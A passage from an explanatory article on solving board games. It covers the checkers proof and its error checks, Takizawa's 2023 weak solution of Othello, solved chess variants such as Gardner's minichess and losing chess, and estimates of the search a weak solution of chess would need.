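| B, second reply | ∞, 0 | ∞, 0 | ∞, 0 |

A disproof number of 0 means that the answer is no, so Black cannot force a win. The program did not need to examine the other two replies to A or finish the line with the capture. This result doesn't show whether Black can draw, which requires a second search to determine whether Black loses. The checkers solver ran these two searches separately, starting with the one that Chinook's estimate suggested would be easier.

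The basic method keeps the whole tree in memory, which soon fills up. The solver therefore used depth-first proof-number search, a version that Ayumu Nagai introduced in 2002. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) explains that this version stays in one part of the tree until the proof or disproof number there reaches a set limit, then backs up to look elsewhere. It can discard earlier results and recompute them if needed, which frees memory that the solver needed for the endgame databases.

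### Why nineteen openings were enough

Tournament checkers begins with three moves chosen at random, because games from the normal starting position so often end in a draw. There are roughly 300 such openings, but more than 100 of them are duplicates that reach the same position by a different order of moves. In 2005, Schaeffer and colleagues expected to have to solve about 50 openings, but they needed 19.

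Players write a move as the numbers of its starting and ending squares, so 9-13 moves a checker from square 9 to square 13. Black has seven possible first moves.

| Black's first move | White replies in the proof | Openings solved | Result for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-13 | all seven | 7 | draw |
| 9-14 | 23-18 | 1 | at most a draw |
| 10-14 | 23-18 | 1 | at most a draw |
| 10-15 | 22-18 | 1 | at most a draw |
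| 11-15 | 22-18 | 1 | at most a draw |
| 11-16 | 23-19 | 1 | at most a draw |
| 12-16 | 24-19 | 7 | at most a draw |

Black opens with 9-13. White has seven replies, and for each one the group found a Black answer that draws. Black can therefore get at least a draw, so the proof doesn't need to cover Black's other first moves.

White's strategy must answer all seven of Black's first moves, but it needs only one reply to each. Against 9-13, White plays 22-17, which forces Black to capture and leads to a draw. Against the next five moves in the table, White also offers a checker that Black has to take. Because Black has only one legal answer, each case requires solving only one opening.

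A similar reply exists to 12-16, but analysts believed it loses for White. The group chose 24-19 instead and examined all seven of Black's answers. One loses for Black, and the other six give Black at most a draw. So none of the first moves wins for Black, and the starting position is a draw.

The final proof doesn't use the first opening the group solved, the White Doctor, which begins 10-14, 22-18. In the proof, White answers 10-14 with 23-18 instead. Much of the work on the 19 openings also turned out to be unnecessary. The manager sent 15,123,711 positions to the solvers, and a later program reduced the proof to 3,301,807. The rest came from moves that had seemed promising but weren't needed.

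Schaeffer and colleagues put the forward search at about 10¹⁴ positions, since the stored tree has about 10⁷ positions and each represents a search of about 10⁷ more. For comparison, they estimated the size of an alpha-beta search without databases, assuming 70 plies per game, of which 23 are forced captures and 47 offer eight moves each. With perfect move ordering, this gives 8^(47/2), or about 10²¹ positions, as stated in *Checker is solved*, the version that *Science* first published online. The printed article gives 10²⁴, which doesn't fit the formula. Combining forward search with databases reduced the search by a factor of about ten million, even on assumptions that favour alpha-beta.

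### How the group looked for errors

An undetected error in an early database could spread to everything that depended on it. While building the databases, the group dealt with a faulty processor, bad memory, a disk crash and operator mistakes. They stored a checksum, a short number computed from the data, with every block of 1,024 bytes, and a program checked it whenever it read the block. They also compared checksums after copying files between computers and found a bad copy at least once a month.

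Once a slice was finished, a program checked that each of its values agreed with the values one move later. This took about 40 percent of the computing time. In 2001 Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice computed the eight-piece databases independently, and the comparison showed that a few thousand of Chinook's seven-piece results were wrong, even though they had passed all of the group's tests.

Wrong values can pass such a test if they agree with one another. Suppose play can go round a loop of positions forever, so the true value is a draw. If a program marks the whole loop as won for Black, each value may look correct because it is consistent with the next one. An independent computation is a much better check, since a second team is unlikely to make the same mistake. Ed Gilbert, who wrote another checkers program, had confirmed all the nine-piece databases and 30 percent of the ten-piece ones by the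 time of the 2005 report.

Repetition caused a different problem in the forward search. A program may classify a position as a draw because play from it returns to an earlier position in the same game. If another game reaches the position by a different route, the repetition may not occur and the value could differ. The manager therefore did not save values that might depend on the route, and the solver used a new algorithm that two members of the group had developed for this problem.

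The proof itself also contained mistakes. The group thought in August 2004 that they had solved the White Doctor, until an inspection showed that the program had skipped some positions where one side was at least seven checkers ahead. They completed the missing work in January 2005. A different solver then confirmed many of the results. The proof did not cover all 428 positions in a standard book on the opening, but it agreed with the book on those it did cover.

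Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a remaining error would probably not matter, because a wrong value 40 plies from the start is extremely unlikely to change the game's overall result. This is convincing for isolated errors, such as a damaged bit, but less so for a bug that affects many positions in the same way. The independent databases and the second solver are better evidence against bugs. Schaeffer told *The New York Times* that the result was a computational proof and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof" (Chang, 2007). Nobody can check every step by hand. The group put the proof online, but a July 2026 copy of the University of Alberta's *World Man-Machine Checkers Champion* page marks both the proof viewer and the database search as disabled.

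### What remains unsolved in checkers

The proof does not give the value of every checkers position. A table of those values would need about 10¹⁸ bytes, or a million terabytes, even with excellent compression. Like other weak solutions of drawn games, the proof also may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake.

Even the drawing strategy is not stored in full. The group saved only the top of the tree, because continuing every line to a database position would take up many tens of terabytes. When a game goes beyond the saved part, the solver recomputes the rest in about two minutes per search, which is within the several minutes per move that Allis allowed for a weak solution.

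Most tournament openings were also still unsolved. Chang reported in July 2007 that the group had solved 21 of 156 and planned to continue with the others. Of the 19 openings in the proof, the group had proved that seven are draws and one is a loss for Black. The other 11 have only an upper bound, so they could be either draws or losses. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007) incorrectly reported that all 19 were draws.

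### Schaeffer's view of chess in 2007

When Schaeffer and colleagues announced the result in July 2007, they wrote that chess would "remain unsolved for a long time, barring the invention of new technology". They estimated that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers. Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum that, even with his group's methods, an attempt on chess would need a breakthrough such as quantum computing. But he didn't rule out solving chess, because the checkers project had taught him "to never underestimate the advances in technology".

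He also expected chess to be a draw. He told TechNewsWorld the same week that nobody had proved this but all the evidence pointed to it. He and his colleagues expected Othello to be the next popular game solved, though they thought it would take considerably more computing than checkers.

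## Othello: a weak solution announced in 2023

In October 2023 Hiroki Takizawa, a researcher at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, announced that he had weakly solved Othello, which the checkers group had expected to be the next game solved. His paper, *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), reports that perfect play leads to a draw.

### The game and its size

Othello, also called Reversi, starts with four discs in the middle of an 8 × 8 board, two black and two white. Black moves first. A player places a disc so that one or more enemy discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A player with no such move must pass. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

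Takizawa writes that Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, some 20 million times as many as checkers. The number of possible games is about 10⁵⁸, assuming 10 legal moves per turn and 58 turns.

Every move fills a square, so a game lasts at most 60 moves and no position can occur twice. Othello therefore avoids the repetition problem that complicated the checkers proof. But it has no small endgames from which a program could work backwards, and Takizawa used forward search alone. In chess and checkers, captures leave fewer and fewer pieces, while an Othello board fills up. A full board can be coloured in 2⁶⁴ ways, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and even if many of these can't arise in play, a table of final positions would be far too large.

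### Ten moves, then fourteen, then thirty-six

He divided the game at two points, after 10 moves and after 24. For the first 24 moves, the proof consists of stored results. From there, with 36 squares still empty, the Othello program Edax searches every necessary line to the end of the game.

Takuto Yamana, who studies Othello programs at the University of Tsukuba, suggested why these numbers work. His article is *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (roughly, "Let's settle in black and white whether Othello has been solved"; Yamana, 2024). Existing programs can search the last 36 or so moves exactly, though slowly. They can also judge positions from the first 10 moves very accurately, but they can't prove their judgments. The 14 moves in between are harder because quick estimates there are often wrong. In the 1980s, a program on an early IBM PC could play only the last 14 moves perfectly, according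 to *Othello. Solved* (Computational Complexity, 2023), a blog post by one of the program's creators.

Takizawa first listed every position with 50 empty squares, treating rotations and reflections as the same position and leaving out those where the player to move had to pass. There were 2,958,551. Edax evaluated each for 10 seconds, or longer if the result looked close to a draw. Takizawa then used these estimates to choose 2,587 positions whose predicted values, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw.

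The selection works like a proof tree, following one winning move where the estimates predict a win for the player to move, and every legal move where they predict a draw or a loss.

Proving the 2,587 predictions required results for 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares. Edax searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions to obtain them, roughly a billion for each. This is about 15,000 times the forward search in checkers, but less than a billionth of all Othello positions. It is also far less than Allis had predicted, which Takizawa attributed to his own search methods. The search confirmed all 2,587 predictions.

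The work ran on MN-J, a group of supercomputers owned by Preferred Networks, mostly during the 20 percent of working time that the company lets employees spend on their own projects. By Takizawa's figures, Edax searches about 12 million positions per second per gigahertz on each processor core, so a single 3 GHz core would need about 1,300 years. Dividing the game into 1.5 billion separate problems allowed many processors to work at once. *Parallel Game Tree Search for Complete Analysis of 8x8 Othello* (Yamana, 2023) points out that sharing a single search between processors is less efficient, because they prune fewer branches than one processor working in sequence.

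### How an unreliable estimate can guide a proof

An evaluation function is a formula that estimates the value of a position without playing it out. The one in Edax predicts the final difference in discs, and its predictions are sometimes wrong. Takizawa's result can still be a proof because the estimates only determine which positions to examine, and an exact search then establishes their values.

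Suppose the proof has to show that Black can at least draw from some position, and the evaluation function rates move A above move B. The program starts with A and lists the positions with 36 empty squares that Black must not lose for A to work. Edax solves them and finds that Black loses one of them by four discs. The program stores this exact result and then chooses B. If Edax confirms that Black doesn't lose any of the positions needed for B, the proof is complete. The mistake about A took extra computer time, but the proof doesn't depend on any estimate.

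The evaluation function could also wrongly dismiss a good move. But to prove that Black loses, the program would have to refute every Black move by exact search, and it would then find the good move. The process ends when exact search has established every value the proof needs.

Edax also doesn't need to find the exact score of every position. If the winner receives any squares left empty, the two scores add up to 64, so the difference between them is always even. A search with limits of −1 and +1 is therefore enough to distinguish a win, a draw and a loss. Takizawa started with −3 and +3 because he was not yet sure that the game was a draw, and these wider limits would have let him keep the results if Black had turned out to lose by two discs.

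Better estimates make the search faster, but Edax's estimates are probably least accurate in positions that rarely occur in real games, and a proof must deal with many of these. Much of the computation went into positions where one side seemed clearly ahead, as it had in checkers. Takizawa concluded that a solver can't skip positions just because their estimated score is above some threshold.

### One line from the start to a settled position

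Players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row, with a1 in the top left corner. Takizawa published one complete game of perfect play, which begins with Black playing f5. Black's four possible first moves are equivalent by symmetry, so the proof has to cover only one of them. White has three replies and chooses d6. The next eight moves are c3, d3, c4, f4, f6, f3, e6 and e7.

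There are now 6 black discs, 8 white discs and 50 empty squares. This is one of the 2,587 selected positions, and the prediction was a draw. To prove the draw, the program had to consider other moves, but the published game continues d7, c5, b6, d8, c6, c7, d2, b5, a5, a6, a7, g5, e3 and b4.

After these 14 moves, Black has 13 discs and White has 15, 36 squares are empty, and it is Black's turn. The stored part of the line ends here. Edax searches the remaining moves exactly and finds that the position is a draw. In the published game, Black continues with c8, and 35 moves later the board is full, with 32 discs of each colour.

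The other 1.5 billion positions are needed to prove the value of Othello, because they show that neither player could have done better by deviating from this game. If a player deviates at any point, Takizawa's program can take the other side and at least draw. His chart of the opening ends in five drawn positions, one of which belongs to this game. Any opponent who plays a move outside the chart loses.

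### Just above the criteria

A weak solution also needs a strategy that runs on reasonable resources. Takizawa wrote a program that never loses. It looks up its moves in the stored results while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to calculate the rest.

Takizawa described his result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, because Edax needs a great deal of computation for some positions with 36 empty squares. At the speed given above, an average one would take a 3 GHz core about half a minute, well within the several minutes per move that Allis allowed, but the hardest take much longer. Takizawa argued that the resources are still reasonable given how quickly personal computers improve. He could also have stored moves for positions with 35 or fewer empty squares, but left them out to announce the result sooner.

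If the calculations are correct, Othello is a draw even if the hardest positions exceed Allis's limit. Exceeding it would affect only how quickly the program can play the strategy.

### How secure the result is

In his November 2023 article, Yamana warned readers that the paper had not been peer-reviewed or replicated. As of October 2026, neither a peer-reviewed version nor an independent recomputation of the whole proof appears to have been published.

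Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, provided the closest thing to an outside check. In *Othello is solved (weakly)* (ernest, 2023), a discussion on a computer chess forum, John Kominek questioned whether Takizawa's modified version of Edax still searched exactly. Strong programs normally save time by skipping moves that a shallow search suggests are bad, which is useful in a game but could make a proof miss a move that changes the result.

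Delorme replied that Edax switches this kind of pruning off in its final search. He then read the modified code and approved it. Before the final search, Edax runs shallower searches to decide which moves to try first. Takizawa had widened the score limits in these preliminary searches to −64 and +64, so that they would look for the best move instead of stopping at one that was good enough. The final search uses the same limits as before, so the change affects speed but not correctness. Delorme found that the change reduced the number of positions searched by about half a percent on 37 test positions.

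This answers Kominek's objection, but it is a code review by the original program's author. Delorme had tested Edax on thousands of positions from real games and was "pretty sure" that its endgame solver was correct. But many positions in the proof look nothing like those in real games, and his tests could have missed a bug that appeared only in unusual positions.

Takizawa considers the result nearly indisputable. Most of the calculations ran on computers with error-correcting memory, and he thinks any remaining error would be extremely unlikely to change the overall result. As with checkers, this argument is weaker against a bug in the solver. The Othello proof relies on Edax for all 1.5 billion results, and it had no equivalent of the independent databases that exposed errors in the checkers project.

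Takizawa published his code and raw results, so others can look for mistakes. Without repeating the long searches, they could check that the stored values imply a draw. They could also solve a random sample of the positions with a different program, which would probably reveal a common bug but could miss a rare one. A program as fast as Edax would take about three days on one core to solve 10,000 average positions.

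According to Yamana, players already regarded a draw as almost certain. Their agreement with the result makes it less likely to be wrong, but can't replace a second computation. Yamana didn't think the proof would change how people play, since nobody could memorise all the best moves.

### Semi-strong solutions

Like other weak solvers, Takizawa's program can miss a win after an opponent's mistake, so he proposed semi-strong solving. His later paper defines it using games in which one player always makes the best move, with a fixed rule for choosing between equally good ones, and the other can make any legal move. A semi-strong solution contains the exact value of every position that can arise in these games, whichever player is the perfect one, and the best move whenever it is the perfect player's turn.

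A strong solution covers all these positions and more, so it is also semi-strong. A semi-strong solution includes the value of the starting position and a strategy for each side, so it is also a weak solution.

Anna and Ben's game from earlier, with 3 moves per position and 4 plies, shows why a semi-strong solution takes more work than a weak one. The two proof trees for a weak solution contain 37 of the 121 positions. A semi-strong solution gives values for the same 37, if Anna and Ben's chosen moves are the best ones. But after a mistake by Ben, it must also prove that Anna's reply is her best, which means examining the alternatives, while a weak solution only needs a reply that preserves her draw. With perfect move ordering and no ties between moves, Takizawa's formulas give 81 positions for the semi-strong solution, 44 more than the weak solution needs.

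For a tree with b moves per position and a depth of d plies, the total grows no faster than a constant times

d × b^(d/2).

Compared with the b^(d/2) of a weak solution, the extra cost is at most roughly a factor of d.

Takizawa tested the idea on 6 × 6 Othello and on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into columns and try to get four in a row.

| Positions examined | Weak | Semi-strong | Strong |
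|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 Othello | 1.34 billion | 43.0 billion | more than 4.47 trillion |
| Connect Four | 96 million | 499 million | 4.53 trillion |

He semi-strongly solved 6 × 6 Othello on a single workstation, including the exact winning margins. The search examined about 32 times as many positions as a weak solution requires. Playing from the solution requires only 97 million of these positions, and the other 42.9 billion are for verifying the stored values. He also tried to list every position that could arise in the game, but ran out of storage after reaching positions with 25 discs. The counts for the weak and semi-strong solutions leave out the preliminary searches that found good moves to try first, so the total work was larger than the table shows.

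Takizawa's Connect Four experiment used an existing strong solution to look up the value of every move, so that the search could always try the best one first. Under these ideal conditions, the semi-strong solution needed about 5 times as many positions as the weak one and 9,074 times fewer than the strong one. A solver without these values would try some bad moves first and examine more positions.

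Semi-strongly solving Othello on the full 8 × 8 board remained future work in the 2023 paper. The results on the smaller board suggest that it would take considerably more computation than the weak solution, which required searching 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions.

### Takizawa's speculation about chess

At the end of *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, given its popularity and the estimated size of its search space. He adds that this might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. He does not estimate how much computation it would take or when it might happen.

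## Chess variants that have been solved

The pieces in checkers and Othello are much simpler than those in chess, so solving those games did not show how well the same methods work with queens, knights and checkmate. Several researchers have tested this on chess variants, which keep the chess pieces but change the board, the rules or the starting position. Two well-known variants are now weakly solved. Gardner's minichess is a draw, and losing chess is a win for White.

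### Gardner's minichess

In 1969 the recreational mathematics writer Martin Gardner proposed playing chess on a 5 × 5 board, the smallest with room for every kind of piece on the back row. Each player has a rook, knight, bishop, queen and king, in that order from White's left, behind a row of five pawns, which leaves one empty row between the two sides. Players in Italy later dropped castling and the pawn's double step, which also removes en passant captures. The other rules are the same as in ordinary chess.

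Mhalla and Prost (2013) weakly solved this version in *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved*. They report that the game has about 9 × 10¹⁸ positions, roughly 1/55 as many as checkers. The checkers proof took years on many computers, but Mhalla and Prost did most of theirs on ordinary laptops, and they describe the result as short enough for a person to check.

They adapted Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine, by confining the pieces to part of its board and changing the ranks on which pawns promote. They used it to build two strategies, which they call oracles, one that draws for White and one that draws for Black. For the main lines, they mostly followed the moves that kept the game closest to equal. They then examined the opponent's other moves, most of which lost quickly.

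The crowded board keeps the proof tree small. A pawn that advances from its starting square immediately meets an enemy pawn, so pawns are soon exchanged or blocked. Pawns also guard almost all the free squares, which makes it hard to bring out the other pieces safely. And because a pawn needs only three moves to promote, a mistake often leads to a quick checkmate.

Mhalla and Prost label the bottom left square b2, so the files run from b to f and the ranks from 2 to 6. In chess notation, "1.b4" means that White's first move is a pawn to b4, and "1...c4" means that Black replies with a pawn to c4.

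White begins with 1.b4. Black has seven legal replies, and the engine found a forced mate for White against five of them, the longest taking 47 moves. That leaves 1...c4 and the capture on b4. After 1...c4 White plays 2.d4, and Black again has seven legal moves. Four lose to forced mates of at most 38 moves, and the proof follows the other three. One of these is 2...e4, which White answers with 3.f4. The board then looks like this, with White's pieces in capitals and Black's in small letters (N and n are knights):

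| | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | r | n | b | q | k |
| **5** | p | | p | | p |
| **4** | P | p | P | p | P |
| **3** | | P | | P | |
| **2** | R | N | B | Q | K |

No pawn can move or capture. Black has eight legal moves, all with the knight, bishop or queen, and each puts the piece where a White pawn can take it. Black is therefore in zugzwang and has to give up a piece. In Mhalla and Prost's continuation, Black moves the bishop to e5, and after the captures on that square White has won a bishop and a knight for two pawns. White then puts the knight on d4 and can move it back and forth for the rest of the game, because Black has no way through.

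They count this line as a draw, although White is far ahead and might be able to win. White's strategy only has to avoid losing, so the proof can stop once Black clearly can't make progress. For the same reason, the proof of White's strategy can skip White's other first moves, while Black's strategy must answer all seven.

A person can check the blocked positions in this proof by eye, but for a forced mate in 47 moves the reader has to trust the engine or run it again. The printed proof also marks one of the mate lengths with a question mark. The risk to the proof seems small, because the strategy would still work if a claimed mate turned out to be a draw. The proof would fail only if the player who is supposed to be mating were losing.

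The solution also differs from what human play might have suggested. In finished games by correspondence and other players, White won 40 percent, Black won 28 percent and only 32 percent were draws. The adapted Stockfish sometimes evaluated completely equal positions as up to six pawns better for one side, and Mhalla and Prost note that the same errors can occur on the full-sized board.

### Losing chess

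In losing chess, also called antichess, a player wins by losing all of their pieces. A player who can capture must do so, but may choose which capture to make. The king is an ordinary piece that the opponent can take, so there is no check or checkmate, and players cannot castle. Under the international rules, a player with no legal move also wins. On one internet chess server, the player with fewer pieces left wins in that case instead.

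Mark Watkins, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, proved that White wins Losing Chess by starting with 1.e3. His solution holds under both stalemate rules. Because White wins, he needed a proof tree only for White.

#### How forced captures shrink the proof

One of the hardest parts of the proof begins with 1.e3 b6 2.a4 e6 3.Ra3, which puts White's rook where Black's bishop can take it. Black would have 31 legal moves here in ordinary chess, but has only one in losing chess because capturing is compulsory.

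Such captures can follow one another for a long time. If White opens with 1.d4 instead of 1.e3, Black has a forced win that the grandmaster David Bronstein worked out.

After 1.d4 e5 2.dxe5 Qg5 3.Qxd7 Bxd7, White's bishop must take the queen on g5. Black moves the king to d8, and the bishop must take it. Black then plays a pawn to a6, and the bishop must take the pawn on c7. When Black's rook moves to a7, the bishop must take the knight on b8. After Black moves a pawn to b6, the bishop must take the rook.

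White could have taken the queen on move 3, so a proof of Black's win has to examine that choice too. But from move 4 to move 15 White has exactly one legal move each turn, always a capture with the same bishop, so the proof doesn't branch on any of these twelve turns. Black keeps putting pieces and pawns in the bishop's way and has none left after move 17.

The proof for 1.e3 must cover every Black reply, and Watkins, in *Losing Chess* (2016), found that Black has only one legal move in about 87 percent of the undecided positions where it is Black's turn. If 87 percent of Black's turns along a line were forced and each of the others offered ten moves, twenty Black turns would produce 10^(0.13 × 20), or about 400, different lines, compared with 10²⁰ if every turn offered ten moves.

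#### The search

Watkins used proof-number search, the method that also guided the checkers proof, on two levels. An upper level stored the growing tree, and a separate proof-number search examined each new position that he or the program selected for the tree. The program ran about 100 million of these searches, each covering about 100 million positions, for a total of roughly 10¹⁶ positions. That is about 100 times as many as in the forward search for checkers, but less than a hundredth as many as in the search for Othello. The work took 200 to 300 years of processor time, and towards the end Watkins typically used 128 processor cores at once.

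Lines ended when White had lost everything (31 percent of the end positions), when White was stalemated (29 percent), or when four pieces remained and a tablebase showed a win (40 percent). Besides the standard tablebases, Watkins built a few larger ones for particular endings, mainly to find out early whether a line was worth pursuing.

Human judgment also played a large part. In his working notes, *Page for 1. e3 c5*, Watkins describes how, after a search stalled, he went back and tried 23.g4 instead of 23.f5. This meant ignoring positions that the program had just solved, but the line was won within minutes. He considers it an open question whether a program could find such a proof without help.

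#### From the easy replies to the hardest

Black has 20 possible replies to 1.e3. Two of them, 1...d5 and 1...d6, lose so directly that the proof needs only 33 positions for each. Others had worked on the game before Watkins began in late 2011. According to Watkins's project page, also called *Losing Chess*, Ben Nye solved 1...c6 in February 2003. Watkins solved 1...b5 in 2012, and Cătălin Frâncu solved 1...Nh6 soon after hearing about it. By the summer of 2014, after a major rewrite of the program to deal with 1...e6, only 1...c5 and 1...b6 remained. The Chessprogramming wiki dates the announcement of the 1...c5 solution to February 2015. The last reply, 1...b6, followed in October 2016.

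Most of 1...c5 took only a couple of months to solve, but one line, 2.Bb5 Qc7, was harder. 19.Nd1 seemed to win for White until a long search found a refutation. Watkins didn't want to waste the work that had led to this position, so he spent extra time on moves the program had scored lower. One of these, 19.g3, turned out to win.

The reply 1...b6 took even longer. Watkins first tried 2.Ba6, then switched to 2.a4 in May 2015. After a few months he had solved most of the lines that followed, but not 2...e6 3.Ra3 Bxa3 4.Nxa3 Qh4. He then spent 14 months on 5.h3, which didn't work. White wins by pushing a pawn with 5.a5 and, after Black takes it, offering the queen with 6.Qh5. Once Watkins had found this idea, the computers finished proving the line in a few hours.

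That last piece contains only 2.6 million positions, a tiny part of the whole. The size of a finished proof is therefore a poor guide to how hard the proof is to find. A search that prioritizes the wrong move can run for a year on positions that are not in the finished proof. Watkins estimated that only about half a percent of his searches contributed to the final result.

The first complete proof had 863,301,867 positions and took up 1.3 GB compressed. Watkins and Klaas Steenhuis, who also solved several other openings, later made it smaller. The following table uses a revised version listed on *Watkins's Longest Games*, a website for browsing the solution. The last column comes from more recent work to shorten the wins.

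| Black's reply to 1.e3 | Positions in the revised proof | Longest win in that proof (moves) | Longest win in the later solution (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b6 | 370.6 million | 148 | 69 |
| c5 | 168.5 million | 142 | 79 |
| b5 | 69.2 million | 131 | 62 |
| e6 | 38.7 million | 197 | 72 |
| g5 | 23.2 million | 123 | 59 |
| Nh6 | 15.3 million | 118 | 47 |
| Nc6 | 9.1 million | 115 | 44 |
| c6 | 2.0 million | 97 | 37 |
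| the other twelve together | 1.0 million | 56 | 29 |

Watkins was surprised by how many people, including grandmasters who had studied the game, told him they had expected 1.e3 only to draw. He called the project "a sort of 'gamble'" on a White win, because he saw little chance of finishing it otherwise.

#### Checking the proof

Unlike the checkers group, Watkins could store his whole proof down to the tablebases. He published the files along with a program that verifies them. Checking the proof is far easier than finding it, because the program only has to confirm that White's moves are legal, that the files include every reply by Black, and that each line ends in a win.

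However, a verifier that relies on a tablebase can't detect errors in it. In April 2019, two and a half years after the announcement, Anatoli Shmarlouski pointed out that the table recorded a win with White pawns on f5 and g2 and Black pawns on f4 and h4, although White had no winning move. The program had apparently mishandled the position after White plays g4, when either Black pawn can capture en passant. About 40 positions in the proof depended on faulty entries, which affected most of the difficult replies. Watkins corrected the tables and published a new proof in which 1.e3 still wins.

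Another problem is that Watkins's tables do not account for the fifty-move rule. *Antichess*, a Lichess blog post written almost ten years after he finished, reports that the proofs for the seven most complex replies include endings in which White takes too long to win. The blogger and several strong players therefore built a new solution, mainly with a version of Stockfish adapted to chess variants. They concluded that White wins in fewer than 80 moves even with the rule in force.

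For 15 of the 20 replies, they followed every line to the end. For the five hardest, they stopped when the engine reported a forced win, so the claim about the fifty-move rule is less certain there. They also used Watkins's proof for difficult positions, so the new solution is only partly an independent check. Still, searching the same openings for shorter wins with a different program would probably have revealed any serious mistake in his result.

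### Tiny boards and unequal armies

Kirill Kryukov went beyond weak solutions on the smallest boards, strongly solving 3 × 3 chess in 2004 and 3 × 4 chess in 2009. Neither game has a standard starting position, so his tables cover every legal arrangement of pieces. The 3 × 3 board allows 54,687,564 positions, and its longest forced mate takes 16 moves. The 3 × 4 board allows 167,303,246,916 positions, and its longest forced mate takes 43 moves.

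Adding three squares to the 3 × 3 board multiplies the number of positions by about 3,000, but 3 × 4 chess still has fewer positions than the six-piece endings on a normal board, and retrograde analysis handles it easily. Kryukov's work on a 4 × 4 board covers about 3 × 10¹⁵ positions, even with a limit of nine pieces.

Other variants are easy to solve because one side is much stronger. In Maharajah and the Sepoys, Black has the usual sixteen pieces and White has only the maharajah, which moves like a queen or a knight. Black can force a win by keeping its pieces protected as they advance, so that the maharajah can't safely capture them, and gradually taking away the maharajah's safe squares.

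Letting White make two moves per turn to Black's one is just as decisive if capturing the king wins. White first moves a knight from b1 to a3 and then to b5. After Black's reply, the knight goes to c7 and takes the king on e8. This is a complete proof that White wins, because the plan works against every reply.

A less extreme case is Los Alamos chess, which researchers invented in the 1950s for a computer too limited to handle the full game. It uses a 6 × 6 board and has no bishops. In 1956 the mathematician Martin Kruskal played White against the computer, starting without his queen as a handicap. He opened with a pawn move and won. *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved* (Sayle, 2024) proved that Black can force mate in 21 moves after Kruskal's first move, so the computer should have won.

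The proof consists of one move for Black in each of 267,410,115 positions. Finding it took several centuries of processor time, but a laptop can check it in about 15 minutes. Sayle attributes the proof's modest size partly to the number of moves available to each side, which was about 28 for the winner and 4 for the loser in positions that weren't already mate. If the winner always has w moves and the loser b, the full tree has (w × b)ⁿ end positions after n moves by each side, and the proof needs only bⁿ of them.

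For ten moves each, the proof needs 4¹⁰, or about a million, positions. If both players instead had √(28 × 4), or about 10.6, options per turn, the total tree would be the same size, but the proof would need 17.6 billion positions. A game in which the losing side has few options therefore has a much smaller proof than a game of the same total size in which both sides have equally many.

Sayle used an adapted version of Stockfish for much of the search. The engine could take more than a day to find a long mate and might never finish searching for a deeper one, so he split the work into about 200 parts. To save time, chess engines identify stored positions by short codes, and two different positions occasionally share one. Confusing two positions hardly matters in a game, but a proof that examines trillions of them will probably contain some such errors, so Sayle checked the finished proofs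 with separate programs and corrected any flaws. The same caution applies to the engine-reported mates in Gardner's minichess and the unfinished lines in the newer solution of losing chess.

Sayle solved only the position after one of White's 11 possible first moves and was still working on the others. The full version of Los Alamos chess, with both queens, remains unsolved. Nobody appears to have published a solution to another chess variant in 2025 or 2026.

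### Which of these features ordinary chess has

Chess lacks the advantage of a small board. In Gardner's minichess, one empty row separates the two lines of pawns, while in chess there are four, so the pieces have room to come out before the pawns meet. Some chess openings lead to blocked pawns, and a drawing strategy could use them, since it may choose the simplest draw available at each turn. But the opponent can usually keep the position open by exchanging pawns or leaving them where they are, so the strategy must also cover open positions.

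Ordinary chess has no compulsory captures either. Its closest equivalent is check, which often leaves a player with only two or three legal moves. Strings of checks make some long mates easy to prove. In most positions, though, the player to move is not in check, and Sayle puts the average number of legal moves in chess at around 35.

The two sides in chess also start equal, apart from White's first move. If the game is a draw, solving it will take more than the single proof tree that was enough for losing chess and Sayle's position. Gardner's minichess needed two trees, but its blocked positions kept both short.

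Unequal armies occur in the proof tree of chess whenever the opponent gives away a piece for nothing. The losing side may then have few useful moves, and an engine can often find a forced mate. These branches would be easier to solve than the balanced ones, but a proof would contain an enormous number of them. Sayle's single example took centuries of processor time, on a board with 36 squares.

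## How much computation a weak solution of chess would take

A program that weakly solved chess would probably have to search at least 10²² positions, and about 10²⁶ is more likely. The checkers proof took about 10¹⁴ and the Othello proof 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The chess figures are rough because they are derived from the number of legal positions on the assumption that chess behaves like the games already solved.

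### Counting games and positions

Shannon made the two best-known estimates in 1950. To estimate the number of games, he used data on master games, which showed about 30 legal moves in a typical position. White and Black therefore have about 30 × 30 = 900, or roughly 10³, ways to play one move each. A typical game lasts about 40 moves per side, which gives (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ games.

Claude Shannon imagined a machine that examined one game every microsecond and wrote that it would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. That bound is true but far too low, because at that rate his estimated 10¹²⁰ games would take 10¹¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

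The full game tree is much larger than 10¹²⁰. Masters usually resign long before checkmate, and the rules allow games of several thousand moves.

For the number of positions, Shannon used the formula

64! / (32! × (8!)² × (2!)⁶) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁴²,

which he rounded to 10⁴³. It counts the ways to place all 32 pieces on the 64 squares. The divisors remove duplicates that come from exchanging the 32 empty squares, the eight identical pawns on each side, and the six pairs of rooks, knights and bishops. The formula leaves out every position in which a player has captured something or promoted a pawn. It also includes impossible positions, such as those with a pawn on the back row. These errors work in opposite directions.

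The best current estimate, from random sampling, is about 50 times larger. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, describes the method and dates the result to 2021. He constructed a set of about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ numbered positions that includes every legal one, along with many that no game could produce. A program can turn any number into its position, so choosing numbers at random gives a fair sample of the set.

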